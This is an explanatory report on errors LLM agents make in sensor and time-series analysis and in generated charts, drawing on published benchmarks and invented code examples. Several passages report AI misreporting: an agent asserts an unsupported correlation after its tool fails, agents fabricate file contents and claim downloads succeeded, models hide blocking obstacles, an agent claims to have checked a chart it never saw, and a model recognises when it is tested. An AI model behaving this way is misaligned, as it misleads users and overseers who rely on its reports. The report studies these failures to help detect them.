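One of the published errors concerns a square wave, a signal that jumps back and forth between a high and a low level. The question was how its period, the time for one full cycle, changed from beginning to end. The code-only agent looked for the points where the values changed from positive to negative or back:

```
sign_change = np.where(np.diff(sign) != 0)[0] + 1
```

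The series had 1,024 values, but the last sign change was at position 510. The agent concluded that the wave stopped there and that the rest was a constant positive stretch. According to the judge, the agent assumed the period stayed the same and missed a later change in the pattern.

A wave can continue without changing sign if both its levels are above zero. This short invented series has a period of four steps in its first half and two in its second:

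```
x = np.array([1, 1, -1, -1, 1, 1, -1, -1,
              3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, 1])

np.where(np.diff(np.sign(x)) != 0)[0] + 1   # 2, 4, 6, 8
np.where(np.diff(x) != 0)[0] + 1            # 2, 4, 6, 8, 9, 10, ... 15
```

The first search finds evenly spaced changes and nothing after position 8, so the period seems constant. The second looks for any jump and shows that the wave speeds up. Both lines of code run without an error and do what they were written to do.

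The same thing can happen when a program counts how often a heater switches on by detecting when the room temperature crosses 21 °C. If someone raises the thermostat and the temperature then moves between 22 and 24 °C, the count stops while the heater keeps cycling. In the published case, the output showed no sign changes in the second half of the record, which was a clue to the problem. The agent noticed this but treated it as a fact about the signal. It could have tested that explanation by printing some values from the second half.

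### An answer without any code output

In another example, the agent had to say whether two series were positively correlated, negatively correlated or not correlated. It planned to calculate the correlation, which takes one line of Python, but its programs kept failing with this message:

```
SyntaxError: unexpected character after line continuation character
```

This message often appears when Python receives a backslash and the letter n instead of real line breaks. If that was the cause, the error came from how the agent passed on its program, not from the correlation analysis. The agent decided that the tool was not working, wrote that it would "assume that the correlation is positive", and chose that option. It had no evidence for this choice because it had no access to the raw numbers.

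The assistant had turned a visible failure into a confident statement about the data. The prompt encouraged this by telling the assistant to choose an option and giving it no way to decline.

In the code-only setup, 6.4% of answers did not rest mainly on code output. About half of these relied on hints in the wording of the question, and only 42.0% were correct, compared with 63.7% of all code-only answers. When the models also had the raw numbers, 5.4% of answers did not rest on code. Most of those came from reading the numbers instead, and 59.3% were correct.

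This kind of error is one of the easiest to catch automatically. The trace records whether any program finished and printed a result, so ordinary software could block an answer when none did. The same rule would not catch the square-wave error, because that code ran.

### How far to trust the error rates

The judge was gpt-oss-120b, so it was mostly grading its own answers. Rechtorík and colleagues checked it on 36 answers that two of them had labelled by hand, and it agreed with the human labels 90.3% of the time. They take this as a sign that the model did not favour itself much. However, most problems in the questionnaire are uncommon. On average, the judge found each problem in about 16% of code-only answers, so a judge that never reported any problem would agree with the original judge's labels on those answers about 84% of the time.

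The two people did not always agree with each other either. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.565:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which they agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If each person had reported a problem in 16% of their labels, chance agreement would be 73%, and a kappa of 0.565 would mean that they agreed on about 88%. They would still disagree on more than half of the labels where at least one of them saw a problem. Whether a threshold is "arbitrary" or a method is "wrong" is partly a matter of opinion.

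The judge also had the correct answer, which helps it find mistakes but can bias it against a reasonable approach that led to a wrong answer. In the raw-number setup, 88% of the answers whose strategy it marked wrong were incorrect, and this bias may explain some of that link.

The large differences, such as 33% against 10% for wrong strategies, are therefore more trustworthy than the exact rates. The figure for hallucinated values is less certain than it looks, because such values are so rare that the sample of 36 answers may have contained none. If so, the check did not test whether the judge can detect them.

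The questions were also simpler than real ones. In the code setups, each series was a single unnamed column in a table, so the agent did not have to find the right sensor or convert time zones. Software generated the series, and the tests did not focus on missing or faulty readings. Gu and colleagues found that such faults cut accuracy sharply, even with Python. Multiple choice also hides small numerical errors, because an agent can miscalculate a correlation of 0.8 as 0.6 and still choose "positive".

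Rechtorík and colleagues expect newer models to fix some of the errors. More capable models would probably have less trouble calling the tool, but it is harder to say how much less often they would choose the wrong method.

### Coding agents on longer tasks

*When LLM Meets Time Series* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight coding agents on 1,054 questions of 33 types, including forecasting electricity demand and finding unusual energy use. The agents used models from 2024 and early 2025, and each could revise its code over up to six turns.

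One task was to find anomalies by comparing the data with a sample known to be normal. GPT-4o's most common failure was a trivial answer, such as labelling every reading as normal. Such an answer has the right format and may be correct for most hours, since anomalies are rare. A building manager would take it to mean "no unusual readings", the same result a correct analysis of a healthy system would give.

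Ye and colleagues counted such answers as failures, but to pass, an answer only had to have the right length and identify at least one real anomaly. When searching for unusual energy use, GPT-4o passed 87% of the time, yet its passing answers had an average F1 of 0.08. If precision and recall were equal, that would mean only 8% of the readings it flagged were real anomalies and it missed 92% of the real ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed every time, with an average F1 of 0.48.

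More recent models still have trouble with open-ended requests. *TimeSage-MT* (Kong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 240 tasks, set as conversations of up to 20 turns, using real data from fields such as energy, climate and manufacturing. All six models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, scored between 35 and 40 out of 100 overall. On a subset of 100 tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 79 for correct code but 35 for the quality of its analysis. Code still helped, because without it the models often made up numbers or statistics.

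Giving GPT-5.3-Codex a library of 226 ready-made analysis routines raised its overall score on the subset from 39 to 45, but the same library raised Qwen3.5-122B's score only from 37 to 38. Good routines are of limited use if the model doesn't choose the right one or combine the results well.

Scores were much higher when the questions were more precise. Yao, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSage-EV*, used regular data releases from public institutions, with the same questions and answer format for each new release. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 86.0 overall. This average includes a language model's ratings of the written report, so it is not a share of correct answers. The scores by type of question are more informative:

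| Type of question | GPT-5.4's score |
|---|---|
| Detecting a change | 96.0 |
| Identifying the current state | 93.8 |
| Detecting an event | 75.4 |
| Explaining a cause | 46.2 |
| Outlook | 42.7 |

The lowest scores partly reflect what the questions require. An explanation may depend on documents as well as readings, and forecasts are inherently uncertain. But Yao and colleagues also found that agents read the wrong rows or timestamps, or used the wrong variable or time window in calculations. These more basic errors can also affect an ordinary question about last week's readings.

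Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 40 in the open-ended conversations and 82.4 on the recurring questions. The two tests use different scoring methods, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but such a large gap for the same model shows that a single benchmark score is a poor guide to an assistant's reliability on a different kind of question.

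## Figures that come from no reading

In the Charles University test, fewer than 1 answer in 200 contained hallucinated values, but the agents there had clean data and only had to choose an option. An assistant in daily use copies readings from one step to the next, looks for files that may not exist, and describes its findings in prose. Figures and claims without a source can get into its work in four ways, even when it runs code:

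- It retrieves the right readings but types different values into its program.
- It can't find a file, so it makes up data and analyses that instead.
- A query or download fails, and the answer treats the step as a success.
- The answer makes a claim in words, such as "significant fluctuations", that no program calculated.

### A normal machine listed as faulty

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026), a test of agents that must read large amounts of data, contains a clear case of mistyped values. The agent had to fetch a factory's sensor readings from 11:30 to 12:30 on 19 August 2025, compare them with each machine's normal range, and save the abnormal ones to a file.

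The query worked. It returned a vibration reading of 1.61 for machine M006 at 12:30, well within the normal range of 0.5 to 2.0. The model then wrote a Python program to do the comparison. Instead of having the program load the query's results, it typed readings into the code, and M006's 1.61 became 2.46. In simplified form:

```
readings = [("12:30", "M006", "vibration", 2.46)]   # the query returned 1.61
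low, high = 0.5, 2.0
[r for r in readings if not low <= r[3] <= high]     # lists M006
```

The comparison is correct, since 2.46 is above 2.0. These are the rows shown from the agent's file:

| Time | Machine | Sensor | Reading | Normal range | In the correct file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:30 | M002 | rpm | 609.19 | 1000–1500 | Yes |
| 11:30 | M002 | vibration | 1.01 | 0.1–0.6 | Yes |
| 11:30 | M003 | temperature | 11.27 | 15–30 | Yes |
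| 11:45 | M002 | rpm | 485.68 | 1000–1500 | Yes |
| 12:30 | M006 | vibration | 2.46 | 0.5–2.0 | No |

Nothing in the last row looks wrong. The machine exists, the time is within the requested hour, the range is correct, and the reading lies outside it, as it should in a list of faults. Running the program again gives the same row, because the wrong number is written into the code. The correct reading, 1.61, appears only in the query result and the database.

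The opposite mistake would be even harder to notice. If the model had typed 0.51 instead of 1.01 for M002's vibration, the program would have treated that reading as normal and left it out. A technician can inspect M006, but nobody would have a reason to inspect M002 if its row were missing.

Zeng, Huang and He class the case as hallucination. The value 2.46 is wrong for M006 at 12:30, but the published example doesn't show whether the model made it up or copied it from another row.

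Even a model that rarely makes copying mistakes will make some if it copies enough values. If it copies each value correctly with probability $p$, and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in $n$ values is

$$1 - p^n$$

An hour of one-minute readings from five sensors is 300 values. With 99.9% accuracy per value, the chance of at least one wrong value is 26%.

### What happens as the data grow

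*LOCA-bench* has 15 tasks. Each task keeps the same instructions at seven data sizes, from about 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Every model made 75 attempts at each size, five per task. A script compared the final result with the correct one and gave no partial credit. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts for some of the models and sizes.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
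|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7 | 38.7 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

(The paper gives Claude Opus 4.5 an overall average of 68.1%, but its seven scores average 60.5%.)

Claude could hold only 200,000 tokens at once and DeepSeek only 130,000, so both lost earlier material, which explains part of the drop at the largest size. But Claude's score had already fallen to 65.3% at 64,000 tokens, when its average run was still well below its limit.

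These scores are not hallucination rates, because some attempts failed for other reasons, such as the agent changing the column names or ignoring one of its sources. In one case, an agent fetched the first 100 products from a shop with more than 200, found none that met the criteria, and stopped. Zeng, Huang and He found that mistyped values became more common with long contexts, but don't report their frequency.

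The same mistake can easily happen with sensor data. If a database tool returns only the first 1,000 rows of a week of one-minute readings, the rows end at about 16:40 on Monday, and the "highest reading of the week" covers only the readings up to then. This is a silent error rather than a hallucinated figure, because the figure comes from a real reading.

One remedy is to let the program call the database itself, so that readings go straight into the calculation and the model receives only the result. With 128,000 tokens of data, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 49.3%, Gemini's from 21.3% to 30.7% and DeepSeek's from 10.7% to 24.0%. Claude's rose from 34.0% to 40.0%, or to 49.3% with Anthropic's own version of the method. Each score comes from only 75 attempts, so luck may explain part of each gain, but all four models improved.

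Zeng, Huang and He did not measure how much of the gain came from fewer mistyped values. But when a program loads the readings directly, as VayuBuddy's programs do, the model has no readings to mistype. The risk is greater when an assistant has separate tools for the database and for Python, and the model has to copy the readings from one to the other. Newer models probably copy more reliably than these, which date from late 2025, but direct loading avoids copying errors with any model.

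### When the file is missing

Suppose someone asks for last week's average CO2 in Room 214, and the file doesn't exist. The first program stops with an error message. The agent tries again with this:

```
try:
    co2 = pd.read_csv("room_214.csv")["ppm"]
except FileNotFoundError:
    co2 = pd.Series(np.random.normal(650, 80, 168))
print(co2.mean())
```

If the file is missing, the program generates 168 random numbers centred on 650, one for each hour of the week. Their mean will almost always be between 638 and 662, so the result is essentially the 650 that the model wrote into the code. The program could also plot a convincing chart of these numbers, with a different value for every hour.

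Programmers often test code on made-up data, which is fine if the answer says the data is made up. It is misleading if the assistant computes an average from such data and reports only "The average was 653 ppm". A check that only confirms that a program printed 653 would accept this answer, so the check has to trace the number back through the program to an actual reading.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tests agents for this kind of behaviour with 200 tasks that involve simple reading, writing and searching under constraints such as a broken download tool. In the paper's main example, the agent can't download a file, so it makes up the contents, saves them in a file and tells the user that the download succeeded. The saved file makes the problem worse because a later program can open it without an error, and someone who checks whether it exists will find it.

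Zeng, Huang and He saw a similar case when they ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's agent framework. The model asked several helper agents to collect quiz and assignment details but didn't give them the tools they needed, so they returned nothing useful. The model then had to do the work itself and, as its context filled up, made up some of the details. It succeeded in 26.7% of attempts with this framework, compared with 34.0% without the framework.

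Current models still have trouble reporting missing inputs. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that, in two tests, its new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. On most other alignment tests, they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section called "Blocker Deception".

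OpenAI also reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. This is encouraging because instructions are easy to add. But a company that builds its own sensor assistant on the same model can't assume the model comes with those instructions, and would have to write and test its own.

The test results may also look better than everyday behaviour. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, highlights OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves more carefully in a test would fail to mention more obstacles in real use than its score suggests.

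Leaving out an obstacle is not the same as inventing data, but it can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose an assistant has to average four weekly files and one is missing:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weekly mean (ppm) | 600 | 620 | 610 | 900 | 682.5 |
| What the assistant could read | 600 | 620 | 610 | – | 610 |

Counting the readings behind the 610 reveals the problem. Four weeks of hourly data should contain 672 readings, and the assistant used 504. If it reports both numbers, the user can see that a quarter of the readings are missing. Tracing the figures to their sources won't reveal this, because every number behind the 610 comes from a real reading.

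### Error messages turned into news

A failed step can also put false information into an answer when the error message ends up where the data should be. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes several such cases in a personal assistant that has run continuously since March 2026. The assistant's scheduled jobs, about 40 in all, collect notes and articles, summarise them and send the results to its owner through a messaging app.

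Wu documented 22 incidents from 9 April to 2 June 2026. These included at least 28 silent failures, which he defines as those whose error signal never reached a person in a form they could act on. This definition is broader than that of a silent error because it includes jobs that never ran and messages that never arrived. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

Four of the incidents involved fabricated content. The most elaborate one developed like this:

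1. A faulty character in a web text cut a request short, and the server replied with an error.
2. The program wrote its error messages to the same output as its results. The text "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" was therefore stored where summaries of the owner's notes should have been.
3. A language model, asked to find themes in these summaries, wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a website for sharing AI models.)
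4. The assistant sent the analysis to the owner as part of a routine digest.

There was no such crisis. The most important repair was a very small change that sent error messages to a separate output, so they could no longer mix with the data.

With sensor data, the result could be a believable number instead of a strange story. Suppose a program expects a CO2 reading and takes the first number it finds in the reply:

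```
reply = "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON"
ppm = float(re.search(r"\d+", reply).group())   # 400.0
```

A CO2 level of 400 ppm is close to that of outdoor air. The broken connection would make the room look perfectly ventilated.

In another incident, the model mixed an old system alert into its reply to an unrelated question and told the owner to change a security setting. In a third, it announced the public release of a software version that existed only in the project's internal change log. In the fourth, the model call for a weekly review failed, so an ordinary script filled the review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had run successfully.

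The failure that lasted 60 days affected a backup to an external drive. The computer's security settings blocked both the backup and the tools Wu used to investigate. The tools returned nothing, and the system recorded that as normal. A sensor assistant makes the same mistake if it has no permission to read the alarm table, gets an empty result and reports that there were no alarms last month. An empty result is evidence that there were no alarms only if the query could have found them.

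People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the assistant's output and noticing something odd. The system's 4,286 software tests and 827 other automatic checks detected nothing wrong during most of the incidents. For months, 67 of the checks had run empty programs and passed every time.

Wu counted only incidents that had gone unnoticed at first, so the study leaves out anything the tests caught straight away and can't show that the tests were useless. Reading the output may also work less well for sensor data. The owner could recognise a made-up industry crisis or notice that a digest never arrived, but hardly anyone would question a CO2 average of 563 ppm.

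The study covers one system, and its only author, Wu, built and runs that system. He classified the incidents with Claude, which also helped write the incident reports and drafted the paper. No outsider checked the classification. The study also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet, so the longest detection delays may be longer than 60 days. Wu warns against applying the frequencies to other systems. The incidents are more useful as examples of how an error can turn into a normal-looking answer.

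### Claims without a calculation

An answer can be unsupported even if it contains no figures. This risk grows when an assistant's chat replies become material for a report. *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models* (Yongchao Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025; not the Zeng of *LOCA-bench*) describes a simulated policy exercise in which this can happen. Language models play seven institutions that shape land-use policy, including a government body, lobbyists and a legal adviser, and a person can take over any of the roles.

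In the published experiment, a single user with expertise in land-use policy played the research supplier, who analyses the data and advises the others. The user had two assistants. One automatically wrote Python code to analyse and chart the data the user was looking at. The other answered questions in a chat, deciding whether to run an analysis or reply directly, and could also write a report based on the earlier conversation.

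This makes it easy for an unsupported claim to enter the report. Suppose the chat assistant says, without running any code, that meat production showed "significant fluctuations". It can then repeat the phrase when it writes the report. If the user passes the report on unedited, the claim is presented as a human expert's. None of the other six institutions can check it, because only the research supplier has access to the data.

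Checking such a claim also requires deciding what it means. These two invented series contain the same five values in a different order:

| Series | Values | Mean | Standard deviation | Number of falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 70 | 14.1 | 0 |
| B | 70, 50, 90, 60, 80 | 70 | 14.1 | 2 |

Series A grows steadily and series B fluctuates, but both have the same standard deviation, so an assistant that calculated it could still wrongly describe series A as fluctuating. In the user's run as research supplier, meat production rose steadily towards its target, like series A. "Significant" is also ambiguous. It can mean "large" or "unlikely to be due to chance", and a claim in the second sense requires a statistical test.

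The other participants may not ask for the evidence. In the last phase, the user recommended spending 70% of the budget on agriculture, and the government body allocated 45% to it. The environmental lobbyist's published objections concerned priorities, such as the urgency of climate change, rather than the analysis. If the report had included a specific finding, such as "production fell in 2 of 60 steps, by at most 3%", the other participants could have questioned it, and the user could have checked it before sending the report.

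## Charts drawn by generated code

An assistant can also convey "significant fluctuations" with a picture, by plotting a nearly constant series on an axis that covers a very narrow range. A chart shows many values at once, and few readers compare any of them with the data. This invented program runs without an error and draws a misleading chart of a room's CO2:

```
ax.bar(["Mon", "Tue", "Wed"], [610, 625, 640])
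ax.set_ylim(600, 645)
ax.set_title("CO2 in Room 214, occupied hours")
```

The program plots typed-in values instead of loading the sensor's readings, so the bars will stay the same whatever the sensor records. The axis starts at 600, so Wednesday's bar is four times as tall as Monday's even though its value is only 5% higher. The title mentions occupied hours, but no line of code selects them. Loading the readings and averaging each whole day would fix the first problem, but the title would still be wrong because the averages would include unoccupied hours.

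### A test with official statistics

In *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts*, Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to chart data from Statistics Netherlands. Each model received the same 25 requests, for a total of 200 request-model pairs, on topics such as cheese production and the turnover of a single industry. Each request came with the column names, one sample row and a description of the table. The model had to write the whole program in one attempt, without access to the other rows or the chart it produced.

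The researchers graded every chart by hand with 22 yes/no questions (8 about appearance, 7 about the code and 7 about the data) and converted the totals to scores out of 10. The last three rows of the table show variants they tested on the same requests.

| Model | Appearance | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-High | 7.50 | 8.97 | 7.37 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.00 | 8.57 | 6.74 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.90 | 8.23 | 6.69 |
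| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 7.05 | 7.77 | 6.00 |
| GPT-4o | 6.20 | 7.94 | 6.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 5.85 | 8.63 | 5.71 |
| Gemma 2 | 5.55 | 8.23 | 4.91 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.95 | 8.00 | 4.86 |
| o1-High with design advice | 7.80 | 8.91 | 7.03 |
| Claude 3.7 with feedback loop | 8.90 | 9.83 | 9.43 |
| Claude 3.7 with loop and advice | 9.05 | 9.71 | 9.43 |

All eight original models scored highest for code and lowest for data. Qwen 2.5 had the second-best code score of the eight but the third-worst data score, so clean code did not reliably indicate a correct chart.

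These scores average yes/no answers, so they don't show what share of charts were correct. For o1-High, a score of 7.37 means 129 of 175 answers about the data were "yes". The 46 "no" answers could fall on as few as 7 charts or on all 25, so at most 18 of its charts had no data fault.

Some faults came from the separate search software that chose the table for each request, rather than from the models. Its first choice was the expected table for only 36% of requests. Suleymanli and colleagues found most of the other choices to be good alternatives, but a similar table may still contain different figures.

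One request was for the regional distribution of newborn boys and girls in the Caribbean Netherlands. The published example shows four answers:

| Model | What the chart showed | Appearance (of 8) | Code (of 7) | Data (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Births by year, with bars for girls hiding shorter ones for boys | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | Births by year, as a line chart | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | One average for the whole area | 7 | 7 | 5 |
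| o1-High | Boys and girls side by side for each region | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Three of the charts could not answer the question, yet each got 7 out of 8 for appearance. One of them, Claude's, also got full marks for code and a point for covering the whole request, although it left out the regions. Counting every grading question equally therefore gives too little weight to a fault that makes the chart useless. The grading was also inconsistent, since Llama's chart got the points for correct filtering and aggregation even though it grouped the births by year.

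Other charts had faults that could easily occur with sensor data. Some models, especially Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, wrote values directly into the code. Some left missing values and outliers untreated, which produced jagged or misleading trends. Some started the vertical axis above zero, which made small changes look large.

Giving o1-High advice on chart design raised its appearance score, but its data score fell from 7.37 to 7.03. That drop amounts to six more failures out of 175, which could be chance.

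### What a "does it run" score hides

Crashes are much easier to fix than wrong data. Ford and Rios (2025), in *Does It Run and Is That Enough?*, had GPT-4o-mini write plotting programs from written descriptions. When a program crashed, the model received the code and error message and tried again, up to three times. This cut the share of programs that crashed from 14.1% to 4.5% on a set of 1,423 descriptions, and from 9.4% to 4.6% on a second set of 1,152.

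Ford and Rios then reviewed 100 of the finished charts. They judged 83 fully successful. Another 11 had the wrong style, such as a line chart instead of a bar chart, and 6 had wrong data or a structural fault.

If that sample is typical, about 5.7% of all requests ended in a chart with wrong data or structure and 4.5% ended in a crash, so a score that counts only crashes would miss the larger group. The 6% figure comes from 100 charts, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 13%.

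A repair can also turn a crash into a silent error. One of the most common error messages in the second set was "All arrays must be of the same length". As an illustration, suppose a program has 24 hour labels but only 23 readings, because the sensor missed 10:00. This line stops the crash:

```
hours = hours[:len(co2)]
```

The generated code removes the last time label, so every reading after the gap is plotted an hour too early. The 11:00 reading appears at 10:00, and the chart shows no gap.

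The descriptions in this test also named the chart type and supplied the data, so the model had little to find or calculate. *DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) set 1,482 harder tasks in which models had to find numbers in long documents, calculate new ones and plot them. One group of tasks used business reports averaging 218 pages. Gemini 3 Pro's programs produced a chart in 98% of these tasks, and the charts passed 74% of the visual checks. The F1 score was 0.45 for the calculated numbers and 0.20 for the source numbers. These scores are approximate because the matching ignores what each number refers to, but the gap between them and the visual results is very large. Tang and colleagues call errors that survive in a normal-looking chart "hidden hallucinations".

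Newer models show the same pattern in spreadsheets. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), all eight models scored higher for a chart's format than for its data on 24 charting tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest gap, with 82.0 for format and 72.7 for data. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best format score, 83.3, but only 60.7 for data. In *DV-World*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) attribute more than half of the errors in newly created spreadsheet charts to inaccurate data.

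Generated code can also plot correct data on the wrong axis or as the wrong series. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' *RealChart2Code* (2026), the commercial models rarely made syntax errors, and most of their failures were of this kind. For example, a chart of a building's temperatures could swap the indoor and outdoor readings, and in mild weather both lines would still look believable.

### Four distortions in sensor charts

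Official statistics usually come as one value per month or year. Sensors produce far more readings, with gaps and time stamps that software has to interpret. The examples below use invented numbers.

A CO2 sensor records 620 ppm at 10:00, goes offline, and records 900 ppm at 15:00. A line joining the two points passes through 732 ppm at noon, though the room could have been at 1,500 ppm or back at the outdoor level. Python's pandas library leaves a break in the line where an entry is empty. It joins the points if the rows for the missing hours don't exist or if the program drops empty entries first:

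```
co2.dropna().plot()                # joins 10:00 to 15:00
co2.resample("h").mean().plot()    # leaves a break
```

The second line creates an empty entry for every hour without a reading. A single reading between two gaps then disappears from the chart, because a line needs two points. Adding a marker for each reading solves this.

The misleading trends that Suleymanli and colleagues found are related evidence, although they did not test this case separately. They also found that models often plotted dates stored as text, which put the dates in the wrong order or spaced them incorrectly. Matplotlib, a common plotting library, spaces text labels evenly. If the times in the CO2 example were stored as text, 10:00 and 15:00 would appear as close together as any other neighbouring labels, despite the five hours between them.

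A chart of a long period often needs fewer points than the sensor recorded, and reducing them can remove a short peak. Suppose a room uses 200 W for an hour, except for three minutes, from 10:20 to 10:22, when a kettle raises the total to 3,000 W. The highest value in the chart depends on how the program reduces the 60 readings:

| What the program plots | Highest value in the chart |
|---|---|
| Every reading | 3,000 W |
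| Hourly average | 340 W |
| Every 15th reading, from 10:00 | 200 W |
| Hourly maximum | 3,000 W |

The hourly average is right for energy use but would mislead someone checking whether a circuit is overloaded. The room-power assistant in Olsson Hall also reduces its power curves to fewer points, so its users need to know how it chooses those points. One chart published by Suleymanli and colleagues shows a good solution, with a 12-month moving average as a thick line and the monthly values as thin lines.

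A shifted time zone leaves the shape of the curve intact. If a meeting in Berlin pushes CO2 to its peak at 14:00 on a summer day, a chart in UTC shows the peak at 12:00, and a building manager may blame the lunch break. Labelling the axis "Berlin time" isn't enough, because a program can attach the label without moving the readings. Here `t` holds UTC times that have no time zone attached:

```
t.tz_localize("Europe/Berlin")                      # 12:00 stays 12:00
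t.tz_localize("UTC").tz_convert("Europe/Berlin")    # 12:00 becomes 14:00
```

A chart with two vertical scales can make unrelated amounts look equal. Suppose that over four hours, a room's CO2 goes from 500 to 800 to 1,100 and back to 800 ppm, while its temperature goes from 21.0 to 21.1 to 21.2 and back to 21.1 °C. If the program fits each axis to its own series, the two curves coincide exactly. The temperature then seems to change as much as the CO2, although it varies by only 0.2 °C. On an axis from 15 to 25 °C, the temperature line would look almost flat. Plotting the series in two panels, one above the other, avoids suggesting that their heights are comparable.

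Users have good reasons to ask for charts that compare quantities with different units. In the VayuChat case study, for example, Acharya and colleagues requested a chart of PM2.5 and wind speed. *SpreadsheetBench 2* includes a faulty two-axis chart. The agent needed stacked columns grouped by year, which its software could not draw directly, so it combined two charts with separate axes, and the columns overlapped.

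### Can a model find the fault by looking?

In that case, the agent tried to check the chart but never saw it. One tool showed only the cells, another listed only part of the data series, and a search of the file found nothing. The agent still wrote that the file "confirms all 4 series are present". The chart met 3 of 23 criteria, and its faults included wrong values and the wrong title. When an assistant says it has checked a chart, it is therefore worth comparing that claim with the check's output in the trace.

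Checking the image of a chart can help a lot when the model has a description of what the chart should show. *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities* (Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia, 2025) describes a system in which one model lists the features a scientific plot should have and another compares the plot with that list. In one example, the first peak should have been near 220 on the horizontal axis, with a height of about 5,600, but it was near 900 and far too high. The mismatch led the system to a line of code that scaled the data a second time, and removing that scaling fixed the plot.

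On ten tasks that required finding a better model for new data, the system succeeded in seven or eight with plots and in four or five with only text and statistics. Ten tasks is a small sample, and the expected shapes came from well-known science. The same method might catch a unit error that makes a room appear to use 85,000 W, but probably not a believable wrong value.

The feedback loop in the official-statistics study also produced excellent scores, including 9.43 for data. But the benefit of looking at the chart is unknown, because Claude 3.7 could also inspect the data and repair its code, and Suleymanli and colleagues give no score for the same model without the loop. Claude 3.5 scored 6.69 for data, but it is an older model. The researchers also warn that repeated revisions made the charts more complex, perhaps too complex for the intended readers.

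Meng and colleagues tested the effect more directly by removing the agents' tool for viewing images. Across three models and five charting libraries, scores fell by 2.4 points on average and by 7.7 at most. The score rose slightly in one of the 15 comparisons. The agents were updating existing charts, so the tool may also have helped them see the original charts.

A chart shows only what the program plotted. If the program draws a line across a gap in the data, the gap looks like steady readings, and a peak that the program averaged away does not appear. Models may treat a complete-looking chart as evidence that the data are correct. In *VisJudge-Bench* (2025), two open models overrated the data in multi-panel charts in 95.0% and 96.4% of cases.

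Models judge charts better when they are given specific questions. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, three models judged Claude Opus 4.6's charts using checklists written by experts, and their verdicts on data correctness matched those of human reviewers in 91% to 94% of cases. Since roughly three-quarters of all criteria were met, a judge that always answered "pass" would also have agreed fairly often. For a sensor chart, a useful question would be "Is the highest point 3,000 W?", but someone must first find the maximum in the readings.

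Models can also misread the values in a chart. *Visual Self-Refine* (2026) describes large numerical errors, missing points and invented points. In its example, GPT-4o could not find the mistakes in its own list of values until the researchers drew the listed points on the chart. People can check an assistant's chart in the same way, by drawing the raw readings as dots over its line.

### Checking the plotted values

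The most direct check is to export the values from the chart itself and compare them with the source. In a spreadsheet, the chart's data range shows which cells it uses. For a line chart drawn with matplotlib's `plot` function, this code compares the plotted values with `source`, the readings loaded separately from the database for the requested period:

```
line = ax.lines[0]
plotted = pd.Series(line.get_ydata(),
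                    index=pd.to_datetime(line.get_xdata()))

for s in (source.dropna(), plotted.dropna()):
    step = s.index.to_series().diff().max()
    print(s.count(), s.min(), s.max(), s.idxmax(), step)
```

For the kettle example, with every 15th reading plotted, the results are:

| | Points | Lowest | Highest | Time of highest | Longest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 60 | 200 W | 3,000 W | 10:20 | 1 minute |
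| Chart | 4 | 200 W | 200 W | 10:00 | 15 minutes |

Someone who doesn't write code can check a chart by asking the assistant to export the plotted values as a table. The export has to come from the chart object, because if the assistant writes a new program to produce the table, the table may be right even though the chart is wrong.

Matching counts and extremes don't rule out every distortion. A line drawn across a gap has the same number of points as the source, and only the longest step between points reveals the missing hours. A time-zone error can also go undetected if the program misread the source times in the same way. Comparing the chart with a known event, such as when the office opens, can expose the error. The values in a misleading two-scale chart may all be correct, so the reader has to look at the axes.

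A chart of averages won't have the same count and extremes as the raw readings. The reader can check such a chart by recomputing one bar, preferably the one that matters most to the decision, and confirming which readings went into it.

The program can mark gaps by shading every stretch without readings that lasts longer than, say, twice the sensor's normal interval, and by printing the number of missing readings below the chart. Sensors that report only when a value changes need a different rule, because a long silence may mean that nothing changed. Many of these sensors still send a signal at fixed intervals, and a missed signal is better evidence of a gap.

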